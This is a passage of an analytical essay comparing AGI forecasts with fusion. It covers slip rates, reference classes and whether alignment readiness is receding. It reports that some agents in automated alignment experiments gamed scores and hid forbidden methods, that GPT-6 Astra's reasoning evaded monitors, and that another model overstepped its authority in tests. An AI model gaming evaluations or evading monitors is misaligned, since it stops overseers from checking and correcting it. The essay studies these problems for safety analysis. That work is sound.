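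The next table includes all four forecasts for June 2022. The forecasts for 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and are the medians of 421 people's forecasts. The last forecast is the median of an expert panel, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Due | Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
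|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2022 | MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| June 2022 | Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| June 2022 | CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| End of 2025 | RE-Bench (AI research tasks; an expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| End of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
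| End of 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| End of 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| End of 2026 | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% | at least 33% |

Five of the ten results beat the forecast by more than ten percentage points, four were close, and one, on SWE-bench Verified, fell seven points short. Faulty tests in the benchmark may partly explain the shortfall. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which found that at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved only the other problems would score about 84%.

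The 421 people were unusually bullish, since half of them expected machines that beat people at every task by 2030. AI progress in 2025 was therefore roughly on schedule for people who already expected it to be very fast. They were most wrong about revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised total of $16 billion. The actual total was $30.4 billion, although they had started from an outdated figure.

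The coding result at the bottom of the table is the largest apparent miss, but it rests on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the article. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 by solving five problems. Earlier models had solved three between them. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

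Forecasters also underestimated AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. In November 2021 Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, according to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a large 2022 tournament, specialists put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8.6%, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, put it at 2.3%. In July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

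The IMO gold came earlier than forecast, but it was a weak sign of new ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the five problems both systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond them. A year later, several systems got perfect scores.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Errors in the original set make the first and last scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't account for much of the rise. The rise counts as an early arrival only if a dated forecast predicted slower progress.

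Forecasts of everyday tasks have been more accurate than forecasts of mathematics. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, listed ten things AI might do by the end of the year, and she scored them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, but video and logistics were only on track. She saw no sign that AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests unaided. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, a slip rate of −0.3 to −0.5. She acknowledged that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Benchmarks have the same bias, because their problems are fully stated and a computer can mark the answers.

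### What the early arrivals share

Four features might explain why some technologies come early. Each has exceptions in both directions.

| Feature | Early with it | Early without it | Late despite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small units made in large numbers | solar power | powered flight | green hydrogen |
| Short, cheap trials | powered flight | Covid-19 vaccines | computer chess |
| Urgent funding | Covid-19 vaccines | powered flight | HIV vaccine |
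| A working principle already shown | solar power | computer Go, as of 1997 | fusion |

Green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, cost more than forecast in 2024, even though its equipment, like solar panels, consists of repeated cells that factories can make in large numbers. In the 2022 tournament, specialists expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. This limits the lesson people draw from solar power, because mass production lowers costs only once people are buying the product in quantity.

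Urgent funding has the weakest record of the four. The Wrights spent less than $2,000 over more than three years, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*. In 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments have since spent billions of dollars on the search, but no regulator has approved a vaccine. Money did speed up the Covid-19 vaccines because researchers already had a good idea of what to make.

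A working principle seems to matter most, but much depends on what counts as one. Physicists knew from the Sun and, after 1952, from the hydrogen bomb that fusion works, but neither resembles a power plant. By contrast, solar panels were already producing electricity when the IEA made its projections, and the Wrights already had gliders that carried a person. Fusion might have looked less close in 1955 if forecasters had required a small device that did the same job as a power plant.

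### Forecasts sampled without regard to outcome

These cases can't show how often technologies arrive early, because people remember them for their outcomes. Few people would still quote Wright's forecast if he had predicted flight within three years. Collecting forecasts before checking their outcomes would avoid this bias.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, established the outcomes of 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast counted as a success if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years in either direction. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37%) succeeded. Mullins estimates that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time.

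Mullins concludes that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But this applies only to events that happened, since the others have no actual date to compare with the forecast. After Mullins removed twelve extreme cases, 423 forecasts remained, and only 236 of them had an actual date. If half of those events came earlier than forecast, early arrivals make up about 28% of the sample. Most of the other 187 forecasts had probably not come true. These figures cover population and economics as well as technology, so the share for technology alone could be different.

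Some of the early arrivals are also doubtful. Experts in a 1964 report predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed they must be misreading such forecasts.

Other collections give similar success rates, with large differences between fields:

- Of 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967, a panel judged fewer than half good and timely, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*. In computing and communications about 80% were correct, while no other field did better than 50%.
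- *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* describes a comparison in which accuracy ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45%.
- Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, rated the accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 as quite high.
- Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of the American predictions from those years had come true or were coming true.

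Wise also found that specialists in a technology predicted it no better than other people did. In Mullins's sample, only 10 of 61 forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded, compared with 38 of 80 that extended numerical trends. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 report, so the low success rate may reflect one unusually poor panel. But the 2022 tournament had a similar result, with individual forecasters failing to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend.

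Extending the trend would have improved forecasts of solar power, which kept growing while the IEA projected flat installations. It would have helped little with MATH in 2021, when the benchmark was new and there was hardly any trend to extend.

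## Whether AGI belongs in the same reference class as fusion

The comparison with fusion is an argument with two premises:

1. AGI shares certain features with fusion.
2. Forecasts of technologies with those features have had slip rates near 1.

If both are true, AGI forecasts deserve the same discount as fusion forecasts. At a slip rate of 0.9, for example, a five-year forecast takes 50 years to come true.

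Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to be "like nuclear fusion, perpetually 5 to 10 years away", which is a slip rate of 1. The only reason he gives is that AGI has no agreed definition.

A feature that AGI shares with fusion is a reason to put them in the same reference class only if it helped to delay fusion. Both are famous, ambitious and decades old, but so was electric rocket propulsion, and it now works even though people used to joke about it in the same way. World of Weird Things blames fusion's delays on underestimated complexity and a "shoestring budget". Underestimated complexity may well delay AGI too, but AGI research is no longer short of money.

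The premise about slip rates is also weaker than it sounds. Fusion and quantum computing were chosen as examples because they were late, and even their slip rates have often been well below 1.

### The claim that AGI is farther away than fusion

*AGI is at least as far away as nuclear fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AGI should take at least as long as fusion because it is less well understood and has less funding. According to the post, scientists fully understand the physical laws behind fusion, agree on a design that will work, and have tens of billions of dollars to build it. For AGI, the post says, nobody agrees on the underlying rules, most experts think existing designs will fail however large they get, and the biggest projects cost tens of millions of dollars.

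One commenter replied that the direction of past mistakes matters more, because fusion experts kept underestimating the difficulty while AI experts kept overestimating it. Another objected that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage. Some evidence supports each view, since computer Go came earlier than predicted and computer chess came decades later than predicted.

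A third commenter doubted that the three criteria predict much. In the 1930s Hitler planned a railway with tracks three metres apart, about twice the standard width. It needed no dramatic new technology, but nobody built it. The Wright brothers are an even better example, because they flew despite starting without reliable data, an agreed design or much money.

The premise about funding is now false, because AI companies raise and spend tens of billions of dollars a year. This removes one cause of delay, but the money may still be going to an approach that doesn't work.

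The premise about designs is now disputed. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company is 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that he has heard for a quarter century that a little more data would solve the problem. About half of the AI researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

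The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi draws a stronger conclusion from the lack of a design. She argues that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build one smarter than people, so the claim that this is likely by 2030 is baseless. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that the same reasoning would rule out forecasting any invention, because nobody can give all the steps to a technology that doesn't exist yet. He is right, but not knowing the steps is still a good reason to forecast a wide range of dates.

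The post was mostly right that AGI has no equivalent of the laws of physics, but it exaggerated how much knowing those laws helps fusion. They did not tell physicists how fast plasmas would leak, and Google DeepMind (2026), which wants to use AI to speed up fusion, describes much of the underlying physics as poorly understood. Physicists can still use the known laws to rule out hopeless designs before building them, whereas AI researchers have to build a language model to find out whether its design works.

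### Definitions, trials and copies

Unlike fusion gain, AGI has no agreed test, and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether it already exists. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says it does, according to R&D World, but he would count as AGI an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says AGI must have every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to come up with a theory like general relativity.

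If AGI is vaguely defined, a company can declare success early by choosing an easy definition, and a sceptic can keep AGI five years away by choosing harder ones. Even one person's dates can vary. In January 2026 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036, but a few months later he said 2030, give or take a year. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, agrees with the earlier statement and expects no AGI this decade. His forecast can be checked when the decade ends, unlike the claim that AGI is "perpetually" five to ten years away.

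Hassabis has proposed a test that would be easier to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovered general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. But he also says today's models have to take in the whole internet to understand the world. Far less text survives from before 1911, so a model might fail simply because it had too little training data.

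AI has a clearer advantage in the speed of its experiments. Google DeepMind says most fusion researchers depend on about ten leading facilities, and ITER will have taken 28 years from the agreement to the start of research. AI companies release new models every few months and run many smaller experiments in between. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

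Suppose a field has to fix twenty hidden problems, and each one appears only once the next machine is built. Fixing them all takes 200 years if each machine takes ten years, and ten years if each takes six months.

The objection is that small experiments can mislead AI researchers too. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better methods reduce the computing needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models, but by only 1.5 in small ones. Some improvements therefore show their full value only in the models that cost the most to train.

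Nature provides working examples of both fusion and general intelligence, but the brain is a more useful example than the Sun. The Sun's gravity holds its plasma together, and its core releases less than 300 watts per cubic metre, so even a perfect copy would be impractical as a power station. A brain does what AGI is supposed to do, on about 20 watts.

One LessWrong commenter took the opposite view, because stars form by themselves all over the universe while intelligence, as far as we know, has appeared on only one planet. That suggests intelligence rarely arises by chance, but it doesn't settle whether engineers with an example to study can build it. People saw birds fly for centuries before they could fly themselves, and engineers likewise can't use the example of human intelligence to work out when they will succeed or whether language models are the right approach.

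Software is also much easier to copy than a power plant. Once one AGI exists, its developer could run it on every suitable computer it can get, whereas the owner of a fusion plant who wants a second one has to build it. Copying would shorten the time between the first success and widespread use, but it can't make the first success come sooner. The copies would also need chips and electricity, and Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

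### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike a fusion reactor, AI can help researchers design a better successor. If the help is strong enough, the predicted dates for AGI should move earlier, whereas those for fusion moved later. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about imminent self-improvement combine a view about the direction of AI with a view about its speed and scale. The comparison with fusion challenges only the view about speed.

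AI companies report large effects, which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

- Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.
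- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

All of these figures come from companies that sell the models. More lines of code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and a share can grow 100-fold if it starts out tiny. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI had made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and these estimates were also self-reported.

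Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much help would be enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. In their model, better AI increases research effort, more research effort makes training more efficient, and more efficient training produces better AI. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth in training efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Training efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The model measures AI's ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Multiplying training efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points, so c is 6.5. The remaining number, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. It has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

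Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. That would make r × e × c about 0.6, so the acceleration would not yet be self-sustaining. Reaching the self-sustaining level of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise roughly tenfold.

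Cunningham and colleagues think four times is very likely an overestimate. METR's range would give only 2% to 4% per point if spread over the same 16 points.

The conclusion is still fragile, because 9% is an average and the effect seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each point added about 17%, which is above the 15% threshold. That threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that training efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%.

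AI can speed up research without crossing the threshold. If each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, the original and all those that follow add up to 2.5 times the original. But the improvements shrink toward zero unless people keep adding researchers and chips.

Crossing the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. A program that runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, however capable the AI improving it. AI might also become very good at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code faster, without getting much better at judging which research is worth doing.

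Good training data could run short too. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in a September 2026 article that this would slow a runaway acceleration but not prevent it (listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page).

Forecasters disagree about how likely a large acceleration is. In August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines chips and better methods, would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. That could happen without a large acceleration, since an AI system could do all the research and still make progress no faster if new ideas became harder to find.

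### Choosing a reference class

The differences between AGI and fusion suggest other past cases to compare AGI with, but comparing it with them leads to different conclusions. This is known as the reference class problem.

Fusion has the same problem, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to fusion power plant cost estimates*, by Brown, Lux and Cowan, applies the method to the cost of fusion plants, so it has to take past costs from other kinds of project.

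One way around the problem is to use several reference classes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has lived in isolation since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much computing the field has, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson then asks what probability this person should assign to AGI by 2036.

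The answer depends on four inputs:

- the chance of success in the first trial
- the date when serious attempts began
- what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year or a given percentage increase in research or computing
- the number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate.

With one virtual success and a first-year chance of 1/X, the chance of AGI in the next m years, after n years of failure, is

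m ÷ (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. After 64 years of failure up to 2020, it gives AGI a 16/81, or about 20%, chance of arriving in the 16 years to the end of 2036. The rule assumes even odds of success in the first year, so Davidson uses four reference classes to find a better starting point.

| Reference class | Chance of AGI in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
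|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

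Davidson lists eleven successes in the reference class he finds most informative, and they took a median of 75 years. Such a list leaves out unfinished efforts like fusion, and he tries to allow for this in his cautious estimate.

He chooses 1/300 as his central figure, which gives 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%, by 2036. Counting growth in researchers instead of years raises this to 8%, and counting growth in computing raises it to 15%, because both are growing quickly. He then combines these versions, with a starting weight of 10% on AGI being impossible, and gets an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100.

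These calculations are a partial answer to the joke about fusion, because a long record of failure matters less than people might expect. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Someone who now thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2036 must be relying mainly on a belief that it was extremely hard from the start.

A critic commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model, called the idea of a "first trial" with a sensible probability "useless". The criticism correctly identifies what is artificial about the model, since research doesn't consist of separate attempts. Davidson replies in his report that the trials needn't be real, because they only serve to spread probability over how much time or research AGI might take. He says the result depends mostly on the inputs, many of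 which he admits are subjective.

The model's more serious limitation is the evidence it leaves out. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the version that counts only years puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 3%. It would give the same answer if AI had not improved at all since 2020. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, so they are a poor forecast on their own today.

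### A mixture of slip rates

Someone who can't decide between reference classes can also give each one a weight. Suppose a forecaster says AGI is five years away, and the slip rate could be 0.9 (as in the more pessimistic readings of fusion's record), 0.4 (as in Sergey Brin's forecast of driverless cars) or −0.2 (as in the Human Genome Project). Dividing five years by (1 − slip rate) gives waits of 50, 8.3 and 4.2 years.

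The next table varies the weight on the fusion-like case and splits the remaining weight 60/40 between the ordinary delay and the early arrival.

| Weight on the fusion-like case | Mean wait | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 10% | 11.0 years | 8.3 years |
| 20% | 15.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 30% | 19.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 60% | 32.7 years | 50 years |

Each extra 10% of weight on the fusion-like case adds more than four years to the mean, but the median stays put until that weight reaches half. (With a smooth range of possible waits, the median would move a little. At a weight of 20%, it would be the wait that 62.5% of the other cases fall within, instead of 50%.)

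The mean also depends heavily on the slip rate in the fusion-like case. With a weight of 10%, changing the rate from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the mean from 11 to 16 years, and a rate of 1 makes it infinite. Nobody can measure a slip rate that precisely, so the mean is a poor guide to how long people have to prepare. Even a 20% weight on the fusion-like case leaves an 80% chance that AGI arrives within nine years.

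Someone would have to give the fusion-like case more than half the weight to conclude that AGI is probably decades away. That is hard to justify because AI has plenty of money, paying customers and quick experiments, which fusion lacked. Giving the case no weight would also be hard to justify, because AGI may need an idea that nobody has had yet.

The weights should change as years pass without AGI. After five years, the early case is ruled out, and a starting weight of 10% on the fusion-like case rises to about 16%. The mean arrival date then moves from year 11 to about year 15. After nine years, only the fusion-like case is left.

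## Whether readiness to align advanced AI keeps receding

The time left to prepare for AGI matters only relative to how long the preparations will take. Alignment readiness requires both working methods and evidence that they work, and the date when both are available could keep moving later even if AGI arrives on schedule.

### A standard that rises with the system

Fusion researchers have always had the same physical target, so each better tokamak brings them closer to it. Their commercial target does move, because a fusion plant will have to compete with ever cheaper solar panels. In quantum computing, the target of breaking RSA-2048 has moved closer, because the estimated number of qubits required keeps falling. The target for alignment researchers moves further away as AI advances, because more capable systems need better methods to control them.

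One reason is that more capable systems do more on their own. Suppose an AI agent breaks a rule once in every 10,000 actions. If each task takes 100 actions, it will complete 99% of its tasks without breaking a rule. A later agent that breaks rules at the same rate, but takes on tasks of 10,000 actions, will complete only 37% of them without breaking one. To get back to 99%, its developers would have to reduce the rate to one violation in a million actions.

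Checking the work gets harder too. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) acknowledges that this method relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

A simple model connects the rising standard to the slip rate. Put alignment methods and the standard they have to meet on the same scale, and suppose the methods improve by m points a year while the standard rises by c. If the gap is now G points, a forecaster who treats the standard as fixed will say that readiness is G ÷ m years away. A year later the gap is G − m + c, and dividing by m again shows that her date has moved c ÷ m years later:

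slip rate = c ÷ m

If the standard rises half as fast as the methods improve, the slip rate is 0.5, which is an ordinary delay. If it rises just as fast, the slip rate is 1, and readiness never arrives even though the methods improve every year. Nobody has a scale for measuring c and m, so the formula can't be used to predict a date. But it does imply that advances in alignment research alone don't show that readiness is getting closer.

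### Dated goals and what happened to them

AI companies have published a few goals with dates. Those below come from OpenAI's announcement, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's online Frontier Safety Roadmap, with its archive, *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | team closed in May 2024 |
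| Amodei, 2025: interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model | 2027 | open |
| Anthropic, February 2026: systematic checks that its models follow its written principles | 1 October 2026 | partly met, then retired |
| Anthropic, February 2026: automated attacks on its own safeguards that outdo its paid volunteers | 1 January 2027 | met on 6 October 2026 |
| Anthropic, April 2026: first phase of a plan for a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | broadly met on 30 September 2026 |

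OpenAI's plan was the most ambitious. Its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them. It would then run the automated researcher on a huge scale to align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It also said that solving the problem included producing evidence that would convince other researchers.

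Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and five people familiar with the team's work supported his account to Fortune (2024).

The four-year goal was therefore a conditional forecast whose condition was not met, much like the American fusion plan of 1976. It doesn't show whether four years would have been enough. It also doesn't give a slip rate, because the team closed without setting a later date to compare with the first.

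Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model. Amodei wanted a tool that, like a medical scan, would examine a model and find any tendencies to deceive or seek power. By then, Anthropic had found over 30 million "features", internal patterns that stand for recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so the known share would be 3% at most.

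Apart from the 2027 goal, he said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would be three to nine years before the scan. The comparison is a little unfair because it uses his early case for AI, but he drew the same conclusion and called it a race. The 2027 goal will be hard to score because he didn't define "most problems" or "reliably".

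Anthropic's other goals are part of a policy that it rewrote in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under that version, a delay in readiness would also have delayed the AI. The new version replaces the pause commitment with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

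Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. One of its examples closely fits the model of a rising standard. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

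Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy at any time, so the policy depends on trust.

Anthropic's alignment goal due in October 2026 shows how hard such goals are to grade. The company kept its principles public and made interpretability part of its assessments, as planned, but tested its own arguments for its models' safety less extensively than it had intended. It also tried a new check of its training data, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. It then retired the goal while it considered what to aim for instead. That left no major dated goal under the heading of alignment, although Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

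The other two Anthropic goals do have slip rates. The first phase of the security plan took 181 days instead of 43, an average slip rate of about 0.8, and the automated attacks took 229 days instead of 316, an average of about −0.4. But these goals concern computer security and misuse, and the company chose them partly because it expected to meet them within months. Alignment has too few dated goals to calculate a reliable slip rate, so any claim about whether readiness is receding as fusion has must rely on other evidence.

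### Automated alignment research

The best evidence of progress in 2026 comes from AI systems that do alignment research themselves, much as OpenAI had planned. Leike, now at Anthropic, worked with Wen, Qiu and others on an April experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

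*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the idea in August to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to trick the model into causing harm. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It then shared the result so the others could build on it.

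The score was the share of the "safety gap" that the method closed. If a model starts at 40% on a safety test and training raises it to 85%, the method has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. The agents worked on three to five tests at once and scored zero if the model failed to improve on any of them. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

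Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to work on, the gains didn't carry over.

The agents' lead over people is less impressive than it first looks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six experienced researchers averaged 20%, but the 85% came from the best of about 150 automated attempts. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also had only up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

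A second experiment is closer to what readiness would require. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was working towards the same kind of audit that produced the score, whereas Anthropic's full training also has to cover behaviour outside those ten categories.

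The largest limitation is that all of these failures already have tests. An agent needs a score to improve, and some failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They expect harder failures to appear only during work that lasts for days, which would slow down each experiment. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, which would mean a slip rate greater than 1 in the model above.

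Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the flagged agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, while others had tried to disguise a forbidden method. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) objects more generally that automated alignment research will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, because the mistakes that survive will be the ones human reviewers are worst at catching. AI systems that share training data may also make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss a tenth of errors, all three will miss a given error one time in a thousand, but three copies of one reviewer could all miss it one time in ten. Correlated errors cause the same problem in quantum computers, where adding more qubits stops helping.

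### GPT-6 Astra

The main evidence against progress concerns chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to The Stack, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that Astra's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend, because the company has no good substitute for such monitoring.

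OpenAI added that Astra evaded monitors mainly in tests that instructed it to, and that overall it broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. So its behaviour seems to have improved while the means of checking that behaviour got worse. Readiness requires both good behaviour and a reliable way to check it, so a developer with a better-behaved model but weaker evidence may be no closer to being ready. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that outside experts fear the design will cause more trouble in later agents.

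The setback also weakens the evidence from automated research. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. There were about 43 cases if the monitor caught 90% of them, and 78 if it caught only half, as might happen with a model that reasons less openly.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within the limits of its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is evidence that OpenAI wasn't ready to align that model. It also shows that the tests could find a serious problem before release and that the company would act on the results. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so the decision did not stop the whole series.

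### Whether the problem is tractable

Leike and Sutskever called the alignment of superintelligence a tractable machine-learning problem in 2023. Several ideas had worked in early experiments, they had useful measures of progress, and they could study much of the problem in existing models. Leike also said that year that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that aligning the next generation of models was much easier. Solving that easier problem may be enough if each aligned model can help align its successor.

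A chain like this works only if every handover does. If each has a 95% chance of success, ten in a row have about a 60% chance, and an unnoticed error would pass to every later model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), welcomed the resources but was deeply sceptical of the plan, because he couldn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are even more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, and that methods tested on systems too weak to do much harm will have to work the first time on one that could take over.

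The two sides disagree mainly about whether results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. The 2026 experiments favour the optimists, but only for small differences in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the Opus 4.8 checkpoint scores 158, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. The fall in monitorability between two successive OpenAI models shows that a method can also become less effective within a single generation.

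### The parallel with encryption

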